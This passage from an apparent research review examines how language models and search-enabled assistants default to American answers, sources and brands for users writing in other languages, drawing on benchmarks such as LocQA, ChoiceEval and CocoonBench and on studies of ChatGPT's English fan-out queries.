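The Spanish example of 911 is harder to classify because 911 is the emergency number in both the United States and Mexico, and Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country. A model that gave this number may have assumed the user was in Mexico rather than the United States. The answer is wrong for a user in Madrid either way, but training the model on less American text would not necessarily correct it.

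### How the language of the question changes the default

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, found that the language of a question makes a large difference to which country a model assumes. They gave seven models 60 short phrases about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", in English and in Chinese. None of the phrases named a country. An annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's rules each one mainly used.

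The table shows the results when the researchers added no instructions. Most of the remaining answers compared several countries or stayed general.

| Developer's country | Language of the question | Mainly US rules | Mainly Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (four models) | English | 29.2% | 0.4% |
| United States (four models) | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% |
| China (three models) | English | 16.1% | 7.8% |
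| China (three models) | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% |

The country a model assumed depended more on the language of the question than on the developer's home country. Chinese models used American rules twice as often as Chinese rules when the question was in English. American models almost never used mainly American rules when the question was in Chinese. LocQA's higher figures for American answers are compatible with this, because LocQA counts every reply that includes the US answer, while Wang and Suresh recorded only the country an answer was mainly about. Both studies suggest that models often mention the United States to people who write in other languages, but much less often answer only for the United States.

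Asking for a single answer can also make an assistant assume a country. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give a single best response, 74.5% of the English answers used US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese answers used China's. The instruction gave no information about the user and only ruled out a general answer. A user who asks for "the best bank" instead of a few good ones may have a similar effect. However, people rarely type bare phrases like the ones in this study, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the percentages.

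### Small countries that share a language

Chinese and English each point to one very large country. The people who lose most from this live in small countries that share a large language. LocQA measures their position with a second score, which compares how often a country's answers appear with how often they should:

regional score = country's share of matches in the replies ÷ its share of matches in the answer key

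An answer that several countries share counts for all of them. A score of 1 is neutral. If Honduran answers made up 5% of the matches in the Spanish answer key but only 4% of those in a model's replies, Honduras would score 0.8.

In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below it. In English, the United States was over-represented, while New Zealand, Australia and South Africa were under-represented. In French, France scored high, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo scored low.

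The score rises by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in the number of speakers. The United States has roughly 60 times as many English speakers as New Zealand, so this trend alone would put New Zealand about a third of a point behind. Population explains about 41% of the variation between countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo has tens of millions of French speakers but is still under-represented, perhaps because people there have published far less on the web than people in France.

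Assuming the largest country can be a sensible guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 people who ask in French live in France and 2 live in Switzerland. A model that always answers for France is right for 90 of them. A model that picks a country at random, in proportion to its share of users, is right for about 81, because it gives 10% of the users in France an answer for another country. But always choosing France means the same people get the wrong answers every time. The two Swiss users are given a wrong answer whenever the correct answer differs between the two countries. A model can therefore have a low overall error rate and still serve a small country very poorly.

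The two kinds of bias also affect different subjects. Questions about the state and the country, such as the currency or the shape of a stop sign, had the highest US bias (0.30), while countries' regional scores were on average 0.23 away from neutral. Questions about leisure and culture had a US bias of 0.07 and regional scores that were on average 0.69 away from neutral. The leisure and culture category has only three questions, on winning the football World Cup, the average number of children and the retirement age, so its scores are weak evidence that a Bolivian who asks about restaurants or shops is more likely to get an answer for Mexico or Spain than for the United States.

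### What instruction tuning changes

To find where the defaults come from, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning. They first showed every model three examples with universal answers, such as 2 + 2 = 4, so that the untuned models would also reply briefly. In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US bias. But tuning usually made the models more even between countries that share a language. Larger models had a higher US bias than smaller ones, before and after tuning.

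The proposed reason is that tuning teaches models to offer more options. Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, an untuned model might give only Spain's, while a tuned one might list those of Spain, Mexico and the United States. The longer list makes Spain less dominant and adds an American answer.

The evidence for this explanation is stronger for US bias than for more even treatment of countries. Tuned models did give more answers per question, and the models whose lists grew most also had the largest increases in US bias (a correlation of 0.95). The link between longer lists and more even treatment was much weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance. Part of the first correlation comes from the method, since a longer list has more chances to include the US answer. But a longer list for a Korean user could add Japan and China and leave out the United States, so list length alone does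 not explain why the United States appears so regularly.

Wang and Suresh suggest that American annotators and product teams may reinforce the default, because they write or rate much of the material that developers use to tune models, but the study could not test this. If Wang and Suresh are right, the default comes partly from developers' own tuning, which affects whether to call it an alignment failure.

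### When the user states the country

The explicit-implicit gap is how much better a model localises its answers when told the user's country than when it has only the language to go by. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, with an example about pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question specified Japan.

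They measured the gap with questions that offered two answers, one of them American and the other from a country where people speak the language. For example, a question in Turkish asked which city the user probably lives in, Chicago or Istanbul. The researchers compared this with the English version of the same question, preceded by "I live in Turkey":

gap = accuracy in English with the country stated − accuracy in Turkish without it

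They did the same for Russian, French and Bengali. For English, they compared questions with and without "I live in the United States". They asked each question with the options in both orders to cancel any preference for the first one listed.

These models date from 2024 and are now old, but their results suggest that the gap shrinks as models get larger. For Gemma 2, it was 35 percentage points at 9 billion parameters and 22 points at 27 billion. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 37 points at 8 billion parameters to 20 points at 70 billion. The largest gap was 68 points, for Bengali in Aya, a small model designed for many languages.

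Larger models had smaller gaps here but a higher US bias in LocQA. The question format probably explains much of the difference. A model choosing between Chicago and Istanbul cannot name both, but in LocQA it can give the right local answer and still raise its US bias by adding the American one. Larger models may therefore be better at recognising the local answer and also more inclined to add an American one.

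The size of the gap also depends on the questions. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model chose the local city 43% of the time when the prompt didn't name the country and every time when it did. Naming the country raised its score from 56% to 79% on questions about food, drink, traditions and laws, and from 75% to 86% on questions adapted from CulturalBench. Guessing would score 50%, so without the country the model did only slightly better than chance on food and traditions. These questions are closer to what people ask when they want a recommendation than the one about cities.

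The measure has two further weaknesses. It compares English with another language, so a model that misreads Bengali will have a larger gap even if it has assumed the right country. It also rewards guessing. When GPT-4o had no information about the country, it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Declining is reasonable in that case, but it doesn't count as a localised answer.

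The gap hasn't disappeared in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better on Branco and colleagues' Portuguese test when told to assume a Portuguese context, even though the questions were in Portuguese either way.

Users don't always have to name their country. Veselovsky and colleagues found that the gap shrank greatly in all the models when they put a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, a city or the currency. Mentioning Selver or Lasnamäe may therefore be enough to place a user in Estonia, if the model has learned those names. Stating the country outright also made the models' stories and other open-ended writing more stereotyped.

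Models still give some American answers even when the prompt names another country. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with a label such as "Locale: Mexico" in front. Among models that got more than 70% right, American answers tended to make up a larger share of the more accurate models' errors (a correlation of 0.64). The researchers conclude that greater capability does not remove the preference for the United States.

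That finding concerns the share of errors that are American answers, not their number. Suppose a weak model gets 40 answers in 100 wrong and 10% of those errors are American answers, while a strong model gets 10 wrong and 30% of those are American. The weak model has given four American answers by mistake and the strong one three. A user in Mexico would still be better off with the strong model, although a larger share of its mistakes would be American answers.

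### When language is a poor clue

The explicit-implicit gap relies on the language of a question as a sign of where the user lives. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this sign is often noisy. It works well for a Turkish speaker in Istanbul, but not for many other people.

A French speaker in Lausanne who asks how to open a savings account will probably get an answer for France. Mentioning Lausanne or Swiss francs might correct this, but the user may not realise they need to, because an answer in good French about well-known banks contains little to suggest that it is meant for another country.

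An assistant that infers a user's country from their language can give emigrants the wrong answer. An Estonian in Toronto who asks in Estonian how to register a car needs Ontario's rules. A model that treated every question in Estonian as coming from Estonia would have no explicit-implicit gap on an Estonian version of the test, but it would always give this user the wrong rules. Wang and Suresh make the same point about immigrants, international students and diaspora communities, who often write in the language they find easiest. Assuming that Russian speakers live in Russia would likewise give those in Tallinn the wrong answers. Closing the gap by tying each language more firmly to one country would therefore help most residents but harm these minorities.

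Knowing where the user lives doesn't always tell an assistant which country to assume, because that also depends on the question. An Estonian in Toronto may want to renew an Estonian passport. A tourist from New Zealand in Spain needs the Spanish emergency number but the New Zealand date for the end of the tax year. An app that passes on the phone's location would help the assistant with the emergency number but could mislead it about the tax year. To buy a plug adapter, the tourist needs to know about both Spanish sockets and New Zealand plugs.

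The New Zealander who stays at home and writes in English gives the assistant the fewest clues about which country to assume. Spelling such as "neighbourhood" makes the United States less likely but fits Britain, Australia and several other countries equally well. LocQA's headline figure of 0.24 leaves out questions in English, so it doesn't describe this user. The regional scores, which put New Zealand among the disadvantaged countries, are more relevant, as is Wang and Suresh's finding that models asked in English for a single answer mostly used American rules. This user can't indicate their country by switching languages, so the assistant has to learn it some other way.

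It is unknown how these results carry over to the smallest languages. LocQA aimed to include only countries with at least a million native speakers of the language, which excludes Icelandic, Basque and, narrowly, Estonian. Models might do well in Estonian, because the language is a strong clue to the country and the Chinese results suggest that models can learn such a link very well. They might also do badly, because they have far less Estonian text to learn from, and the 68-point gap for Bengali shows how badly a model can do even in a language with many more speakers. Basque would be a harder test because the Basque provinces have separate tax rules. Extending the test to Estonia or Iceland would require translating 44 questions and looking up 44 answers for each country.

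## What live web search adds and which sources it reaches

An assistant with live search can check Selver's delivery page to find out where Selver delivers, even if it didn't learn this in training. Search should therefore make gaps in training matter less, especially for small places, where the gaps are largest. Many people could benefit, since OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

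The gains from live search look modest so far. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which connecting Gemini to Google search made it slightly more accurate on questions about local cultures. But Gemini also became more likely to choose stereotyped answers, and its open-ended stories showed no greater familiarity with the culture. Search can also bring in foreign material. In Ceron and colleagues' test, answers presented American rules as universal more often with live search than without it.

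### From one question to several searches

ChatGPT answers some questions from its training alone, and its cheaper models do so more often because searching costs money, according to Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*. When ChatGPT does search, OpenAI explains, it often sends rewritten versions of the question (fan-out queries) to outside search providers, and it may send more specific ones after the first results come back. ChatGPT then links to only a few of the pages it retrieved.

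An assistant can change the meaning of a question when it rewrites it as search queries. In *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't* (February 2026), Rudzki asked ChatGPT in Spanish for the best cosmetics brands. The first background query, "best cosmetic brands skincare makeup top brands", was in English. The second was in Spanish but specified top *global* brands, which Rudzki's question had not. The answer included no Spanish brands. This is a single test, but it shows how an assistant's search queries can lead it away from local brands before it opens a page.

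The number and form of these queries changed when GPT-5.6 became ChatGPT's default model in the summer of 2026. In one of several measurements by search marketers collected by Search Engine Journal, the share of questions with only one background query fell from 94% to 43.5%, and the average number of pages retrieved rose from about 12 to 24. Searches limited to one named website rose from 0.3% of background queries to about 23%.

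A smaller measurement in the same article matters more for local firms. Suganthan Mohanadasan found that 21 of ChatGPT's 27 opening queries contained brand names the user had not mentioned. When asked for the best AI note-taking app, for example, ChatGPT listed Notion AI, Otter and several others in its first query. It cited the brands named in its queries 68.9% of the time, but only 2.1% of the pages it had merely fetched. The sample came from one account in Dubai and was mostly questions about software, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

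If ChatGPT treats groceries the same way, the gap in training that search was meant to fill also affects what it searches for. A model that cannot recall Selver will not name it in its first query or search Selver's website. A general query in Estonian for grocery delivery avoids this problem, because the results can include names the model could not recall.

### English searches for questions in other languages

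Rudzki found that ChatGPT does much of its background research in English, whatever language the user writes in. He works for Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers. The study covered more than 10 million questions and 20 million background queries. It kept only cases where the user's location matched the language, such as Polish questions from Poland, so that ChatGPT had no obvious reason to search abroad.

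When users asked ChatGPT questions in languages other than English, 43% of its background search queries were in English. About 78% of the questions led to at least one English query, from 66% of those in Spanish to 94% of those in Turkish. ChatGPT usually began searching in the user's language and added English later.

The text also includes the claim that every non-English session included an English search. That can't be right if the highest rate for any language was 94%, yet Peec AI repeats both claims side by side in its documentation. The 78% figure is more believable because it fits the range for individual languages.

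A larger problem is that the questions did not come from ordinary users, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries* points out. Peec's customers choose them, and its software puts them to ChatGPT every day through an automated browser. Firms that pay to track their brands are likely to choose questions about products, so the study may describe shopping advice better than ChatGPT use in general. Its data also predate GPT-5.6.

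An English query doesn't necessarily produce a worse answer, and Rudzki offers only individual tests as evidence that it does. When a user with a Polish address asked in Polish for the best auction portals, ChatGPT left out Allegro, Poland's leading online marketplace, or placed it far below eBay. The wording may have contributed, since eBay is closely associated with auctions and Allegro is now mainly a place to shop. It is harder to excuse the result of another test, in which a request in German for German software companies returned none from Germany.

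Why ChatGPT switches to English is unclear. Rudzki suggests that English pages look more authoritative because they have more links and citations, and that searching the larger body of English text lowers the risk of finding nothing useful. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's documentation does not explain how ChatGPT chooses its query language.

### Local sites that get through

Local firms appear in AI answers more than the Allegro case suggests. Żatuchin found that assistants with live search named local champions far more often when asked in the firm's home language than in English. Data on where users go next support the same conclusion. Aleyda Solis' *Where AI Search Sends Traffic* uses estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics firm, of 87.6 million shopping, finance and travel visits that began with a click on a link in an AI answer in ten countries in March 2026.

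In the Netherlands, the Dutch shop bol.com received 17.9% of shopping clicks, more than Amazon. Mercado Livre, the Brazilian arm of a Latin American marketplace, led in Brazil with 20.7%. The most visited travel sites in Germany and Italy belonged to railways rather than Booking.com. Solis suggests such sites do well because they have the timetables, stock and prices that an answer needs. However, Amazon took 46.2% of shopping clicks in Italy, and the American payments firm Stripe led finance in seven of the ten countries.

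Clicks are an imperfect guide to what assistants recommend. A Dutch user who sees links to Amazon and bol.com may choose bol.com because it is familiar, so its share of clicks would exceed its share of mentions. The figures also combine ChatGPT with other assistants. The Netherlands, with about 18 million people, is the smallest of the ten countries, so the data don't show whether an Estonian shop does as well as bol.com.

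The choice of assistant seems to make a large difference. In Search Engine Land's *Should multilingual websites add English pages for AI visibility?*, Pieter Serraris of OMcollective, a Belgian marketing agency, looked at websites that already had pages in several languages. He divided the English pages' share of AI use by their share of ordinary search activity to get an index, where 1 is neutral. If English pages account for 30% of a site's search activity and 78% of what an assistant uses, the index is 2.6.

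| Assistant | English index | What the index compares |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 2.6 | English share of pages fetched for live answers, and of pages fetched by Google's crawler |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 1.07 | English share of AI citations, and of appearances in Bing results |
| Google's AI answers | 0.79 | English share of appearances in AI answers, and in Google results |

Unlike the other two figures, ChatGPT's comes from the logs of 26 sites, and some of the breakdowns use fewer than ten. Such logs do not normally show what language the user wrote in, so ChatGPT may have fetched some of the English pages for people who asked in English. Still, OpenAI's crawler for training data took a smaller share of English pages than Google's crawler did, while its crawler for live answers took about three times Google's share. Serraris concludes that the preference for English arises when ChatGPT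 answers rather than in training. He attributes the better results for Copilot and Google to search indexes that have handled many languages for years.

Independent research on health questions also found that the sources Google shows depend on the language of the question. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) compared AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results, for the same questions in English and in each country's main language. Local sources made up a much larger share when the question was in the local language, reaching 57.5% in Japan and 36.4% in South Korea. People in Singapore or Malaysia who search in English out of habit therefore see fewer sources from their own health system.

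Some assistants find far fewer sources in small languages. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of mental health questions, ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources per answer in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. A third of its Twi answers had no sources. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources per answer in each of the seven languages tested.

### When an English search is the better one

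For some questions, it makes sense to search in English. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* that much of the apparent preference for English merely reflects where the evidence is. By their count, English Wikipedia had the necessary passage for 73% of a set of translated trivia questions, and Korean Wikipedia had it for less than 1%. Translating the Korean questions into English before searching raised one model's score from 40% to 55%.

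Park and colleagues then adjusted statistically for the location of the evidence and reanalyzed the results for retrievers, the programs that select pages for a model to read. Much of the English advantage disappeared, and they conclude that retrievers work best when the question and the page are in the same language. In their own figures, however, this pattern did not hold for every language. Pages in the question's language came first for four of the eight languages tested, but English stayed slightly ahead for French, Italian and Spanish.

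By the same reasoning, English is the wrong search language for local questions such as grocery delivery in Tallinn, where the best evidence is on Estonian pages. Even when English pages contain the answer, they can be harder for models to use. *MLAIRE* (2026), a method for testing multilingual search, found that models answered non-English questions less accurately from an English passage than from a passage with the same meaning in the question's language.

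An assistant may fetch a page without using it in its answer. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) tested how a document's language affects this by giving six open models several English documents and a statement that one of them supported. They then translated only the supporting document and checked whether the model still cited it. With questions in English, the rate of correct citations fell by an average of 8 percentage points when the document was in Spanish and 24 points when it was in Swahili. When the question was in another language, models tended to favour documents in that language. Once ChatGPT has fetched Selver's page, the page should therefore have a reasonable chance of influencing the answer to an Estonian question, and a worse one if a foreigner in Tallinn asks in English. The models tested had at most 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect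 may differ in leading assistants.

Newer systems readily change languages but often choose badly. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) contains 200 search tasks that each require evidence in at least two languages. One involves a church whose name is in French on Wikidata, a public database, and a person whose name is in Serbian there. Of the ten recent models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score, 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest, 33.8%.

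Only 5.8% of the errors came from staying in the question's language or falling back on English. In 22.2% the model switched to a wrong language, and in 37.8% it searched in some of the necessary languages but not all, so telling an assistant to stop searching in English would probably solve only part of the problem. These tasks are much harder than finding a grocer, though, since a question in Estonian about Tallinn already indicates the language to search in.

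An assistant can also need many searches to find terms that work. *BabelArena* (2026) tested shopping agents, which are assistants that search for products and fill a cart, and all five models needed more searches in languages with little text. On one Telugu task, Qwen-3.8-Max began with English phrases that returned nothing. It found the right products only when it searched in Telugu, around its 160th action. An ordinary chat assistant would probably have stopped searching long before that.

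Even a search in the right language sometimes finds nothing. In *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026), Google returned no documents for 54.8% of Basque queries about clinical cases, but found some for every English one. A language model wrote the queries, so awkward Basque may explain some of the failures. There is also little medical text in Basque. To find a shop in Bilbao, an assistant could still search in Spanish, which would find far more than Basque and keep the search in the right country.

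### What assistants cite on local matters

Assistants often neglect local journalism even in English. Searchable, another firm that sells AI visibility services, asked five assistants 20 questions about each of 100 UK towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning and local events. Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, reports that ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. The article also reports that 21.2% of ChatGPT's citations were to local newspapers and 18.8% to national ones. The 0.9% and the 21.2% can't be shares of the same total, so neither is a safe estimate of how much ChatGPT relies on the local press. Only one local title, Wales Online, was among ChatGPT's 20 most cited news sources.

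A council website is still a local source, and usually the best one for rubbish collection days or planning applications. It is a poor source on whether the council is doing a good job. It also won't help someone choose a restaurant, but a local newspaper's reviews would.

Kerche and colleagues searched for coverage of 1,901 news events in nine Latin American countries, using three search engines and four language models with web access. When people searched from their own country in their own language, the search engines took only 41.3% of their news from domestic outlets. The language models' share was between 3.6 and 11.6 percentage points lower. The events date from spring 2025, so the models are old, but most of the shortfall in domestic sources also appeared in ordinary search engines, which many assistants rely on.

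Citations can match the user's language and still come from the wrong country. *Sources of Truth* found that questions in Spanish often led to Spanish-language pages on US government websites. A reader in Honduras can understand such a page, but any clinic or helpline it lists is likely to be American. Other citations match neither the user's language nor their country. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), nine of the ten most cited websites were mainly in English, although most of the regions covered were not English-speaking. For questions in Russian, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, more than twice the share of RBC, the most cited Russian outlet.

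The largest collection of citations about brands gives a more mixed picture. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, counted 167,551 links in answers about 128 brands, using data from Rankfor.AI, the visibility firm he works for. In the main part of the data, which covers 12 languages, Wikipedia was the most cited website in 11, including Estonian, but it received only 4% to 6% of the links in each. The count combines all language editions of Wikipedia, so it doesn't show whether Estonian answers cited the Estonian edition or the English one. In Lithuanian, the most cited website was vz.lt, a domain that a business newspaper shares with a company directory.

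About 82% of the links in this part of the data went to websites not associated with the brand. In his November 2026 revision, Żatuchin withdrew an earlier figure of 85.7% because he could not reproduce it, and no one has checked the new classification by hand. Perplexity supplied more than two thirds of the links. If the figure is roughly right, assistants get most of what they read about a firm from other people's websites, and few of those mention a small shop.

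Such counts go out of date quickly. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by as much as 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable.

### The incentive to publish in English

If an assistant searches in English, a firm can try to be found by publishing in English. Peec AI recommends publishing English versions of key product pages and getting mentioned in English-language lists, and it sells a tool for choosing which ones. Search Engine Land quotes Stephen Burns of Common Crawl calling a good English version "one of the few content-side moves that widens your footprint".

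Search Engine Land compared sites with and without an English section, adjusting for how often each appeared in ordinary search. In Copilot, sites with English pages received 892 citations per 10,000 search appearances, 52% more than the 585 for sites without them. The difference was 122% in ChatGPT and 28% in Google's AI answers, though in Google's case it fell to 9% for the typical site when outliers were excluded. Firms with English pages are probably larger and more active abroad, and other websites probably write about them more. Some of the difference would probably exist without the translation, so a grocer that added English pages should expect a smaller gain.

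An English section also has to be kept up to date. One bank in the data had updated its rates in Dutch and French but left an old English PDF online, and the assistant quoted the PDF to customers. A Tallinn grocer would have to enter each change in prices or delivery areas on a second set of pages that few of its customers read, and leaving those pages outdated could be worse than having none.

The incentive to translate pages into English is also wasteful for the market as a whole. Suppose ten Tallinn grocers compete for five places in an answer. A grocer that translates its pages may take a place from another, but if all ten do it, they have all paid for translation and there are still only five places. Users may get better answers than they would from foreign pages, but mainly because the firms have made up for the assistant's failure to search in Estonian. Small firms are the least able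 to afford translation, and the money they spend on it can't go toward better Estonian pages.

### Firms with little on the web

Translation doesn't help a firm that has hardly any web pages about it. A village car mechanic may have a phone number, a map listing and many satisfied customers, but no reviews. An assistant could still recommend the mechanic if the model learned the firm's name in training, but a name that is rare on the web is probably rare in the training data too.

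*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that 87% of about 60,000 brand mentions had a match in the pages cited at the time. Those mentions did not necessarily come from the pages, since a model may generate a brand name first and then find a page that mentions it. Either way, a firm that no web page mentions has little chance of appearing in an answer, and directing the assistant to local websites would not help.

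A firm with a website can have a related problem if the assistant looks for it at the wrong address. In tests by Malte Landwehr, described in Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT looked for the software company Census at census.com, an unused address that was for sale, instead of the company's actual site, getcensus.com. Someone could buy such an address and publish false prices or a fake support number for the assistant to find. In a 2025 study by Netcraft, a security firm, about a third of the login links that language models supplied led to domains the brand did not own, and smaller brands were the most exposed.

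In a search for a café or a mechanic, the user's location may matter more than the business's website. ChatGPT can use a phone's location to answer questions about nearby businesses, but OpenAI leaves this setting off by default. Without it, a user who wants a mechanic in the next village usually has to name the village. Either way, the mechanic needs a listing somewhere the search can reach.

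## Which firms and products assistants name

An assistant can leave out firms the user could actually use because it lacks local knowledge, assumes the wrong country or searches in the wrong language. Some researchers who counted the firms assistants recommended found American firms in most answers, while others found leading local firms in nearly all of them. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers asked for recommendations.

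### Associations with global and local brands

*Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), an early study, tested four models that are now out of date, including GPT-4o, on brands of shoes, clothing, drinks and electronics. In one experiment, the models completed sentences about a brand with a positive, neutral or negative word, such as "fashionable", "alright" or "unfashionable". In another, they were given the word and chose the brand. The models tended to pair positive words with global brands such as Nike and negative words with local ones such as Jmofs, a Nigerian shoe brand.

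The association was weak when the sentences named actual firms. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, GPT-4o scored 0.14 when choosing a word for a named brand and 0.06 when choosing a named brand for a word. When the sentences said only "global brand" or "local brand", the scores rose to 0.39 and 0.57. The models seem to associate lower quality with local brands in general more than with particular firms.

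The result changed when the user stated a country. Kamruzzaman and colleagues told the models "I'm from [country]" for each of 193 countries and asked whether to buy a global or a local brand at the same price. GPT-4o chose the local brand 75% of the time, Llama 3 85% and Mistral 76%, but Gemma only 23%. The choice also varied by product, with GPT-4o choosing the local brand for shoes in 99% of cases and the global brand for electronics in 98%.

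This is weaker evidence that assistants recommend local firms than it looks, because the only options were the words "global brand" and "local brand". A model could favour "local brand" without being able to name a local firm, such as an Estonian shoemaker.

Stating the country also led to assumptions about wealth. When the user wanted gifts for two friends, one in a rich country and one in a poor one, GPT-4o suggested a luxury brand for 99% of the friends in rich countries and 2% of those in poor ones. The instructions allowed the same suggestion for both friends. Naming both countries in one question probably encouraged the contrast, so the difference might be smaller if the user asked about only one friend.

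### English questions from Sweden

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChoiceEval, a test of which firms assistants name unprompted. It has 2,070 questions on ten topics, including hotel chains, running shoes and universities. GPT-4o wrote 23 questions on each topic for each of nine kinds of user, such as people on a tight budget or people who care about the environment, and the researchers checked the questions.

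The researchers collected the answers in March 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all of which newer models have since replaced. They asked every question in English from Sweden, each in a new chat with no information about the user. They then used GPT-4o to extract the first five recommendations from each answer.

ChoiceEval's inclusion rate is the recommendation share of a model's favourite, meaning the name it includes most often on a topic:

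inclusion rate = answers with the favourite among the first five names ÷ all questions on the topic

GPT-4o recommended Marriott more often than any other hotel chain, with an inclusion rate of 77.2%. Across the ten topics, the average inclusion rate for each of the three models' top recommendations was between 70% and 76%, so these recommendations changed little with the kind of user asking.

A log ratio compares regions. For each kind of user, the researchers counted how many of the top-five places went to American and to European names and calculated

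log ratio = ln[(American places + 0.5) ÷ (European places + 0.5)]

They then averaged the result over the nine kinds of user. Adding 0.5 avoids dividing by zero. A log ratio of 0 means names from both regions appear equally often, and a positive one means American names appear more. For GPT-4o and hotels the average was 1.17, so American hotel chains appeared about 3.2 times (e^1.17) as often as European ones.

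GPT-4o and Gemini favoured American names over European ones in all eight topics that allowed the comparison. Rienecker and colleagues write that the ratio approached or exceeded 7 to 1 in all their comparisons, but nearly half of the figures in their tables for these two models are lower. Asian smartphone brands, for example, appeared slightly more often than American ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, favoured American names less than the other two models on most topics, but not less than GPT-4o on hotels, phone companies or universities.

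The effect of leaving out the user's country is clearest with phone companies. Gemini and DeepSeek named Verizon most often, with inclusion rates of 88.0% and 85.5%, while GPT-4o named T-Mobile most often, at 93.2%. Neither company sells mobile plans to households in Sweden, where people use companies such as Telia and Tele2, so these recommendations are no use to a Swede choosing a plan. American recommendations for shoes or hotels may still be useful, because a Swede can buy Nike shoes or stay at a Marriott.

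Suggestions for weekend trips had the same fault. The top suggestion was Asheville, North Carolina, from Gemini, Portland from GPT-4o and Paris from DeepSeek. Of the three, only Paris suits a weekend trip from Stockholm.

These answers show that an English question from a Swedish internet address was not enough to bring up a Swedish company. Nobody asked for one, so the answers don't show that the models lacked information about Telia. Rienecker and colleagues also compare the lists with outside rankings, but a firm's place in a world ranking matters little to a user it doesn't serve.

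### Naming a leader and recommending another firm

Newer models still assume an American market when the question gives no country, but they don't simply recommend its biggest firms. In September and October 2026, *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 current models in English about 42 kinds of product and service. One question asked the model to name a brand. Another asked for a recommendation and then, in the same conversation, "Which one would you pick?"

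The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories.

| Category | Brand named most often | Brand picked most often |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoe | Nike | Brooks |
| Search engine | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| Airline | Delta | Singapore Airlines |
| Supermarket | Walmart | Aldi |
| Bank | Chase | Ally Bank |
| Mobile carrier | Verizon | T-Mobile |

The brands that models named were market leaders, but many of the brands they picked were smaller, with a following among specialists or enthusiasts. The brand a model named was on its list of recommendations 83% of the time but was its final pick only 31% of the time. A high inclusion rate, as in ChoiceEval, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model would choose that firm.

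This complicates the idea that assistants recommend whatever people mention most. For a user outside the United States, though, the change often makes no difference. DuckDuckGo works in Estonia, but Ally Bank is an American bank and Aldi has no Estonian shops. For banks and supermarkets, the models replaced one firm that an Estonian can't use with another. These answers aren't mistakes in themselves, since the only clue to the user's country was that the questions were in English.

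Parikh also looked for the training stage that produces the picks, using three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. After pretraining, the models already connected the recommended brands with phrases that give advice. Instruction tuning changed little when the models had to choose from a fixed list. The larger change came in the next stage, preference training, in which a model sees two answers to the same request, one of them marked as better, and the computer adjusts it to make the better one more probable relative to the other. This raised the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the best-known one by 11 to 24 percentage points. (When one of the models wrote its picks freely, they changed only at a still later stage.)

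The training pairs contained almost no brands. Among 260,000 pairs for one family of models, the better answer recommended one of the brands the models picked only three times. Parikh suspects that the preferences come indirectly from the other models that judge the answers. In the one case that allowed a test, GPT-4o had been the judge, and preference training moved the picks 8 points towards GPT-4o's own. If Parikh is right, a developer could add a lot of Estonian text in pretraining and still get recommendations that reflect an American model's preferences.

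Web search doesn't necessarily correct this, because an assistant may not use it. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same questions with web search available, and it didn't search in any of the 42 categories. The questions were very short and general, so an assistant might search more often for a user who describes what they need.

### Local champions in their home language

All these questions were in English. Żatuchin's June 2026 study of European brands compared answers in English with answers in the languages of the brands' home markets. It covered 66 brands from 11 markets in northern, Baltic and central Europe, in 12 languages. In April and May 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity Sonar Pro gave 35,640 answers with live search, or 15 per brand in each language from each model.

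Asking in a brand's home language instead of English raised recommendation share by 0.80 for local champions and by 0.15 for global brands. Because a share can't exceed 1, local champions must have appeared, on average, in at most a fifth of the English answers and at least four fifths of the home-language answers. The tone of the answers changed much less. In English, the assistants mostly left local champions out rather than describing them unfavorably.

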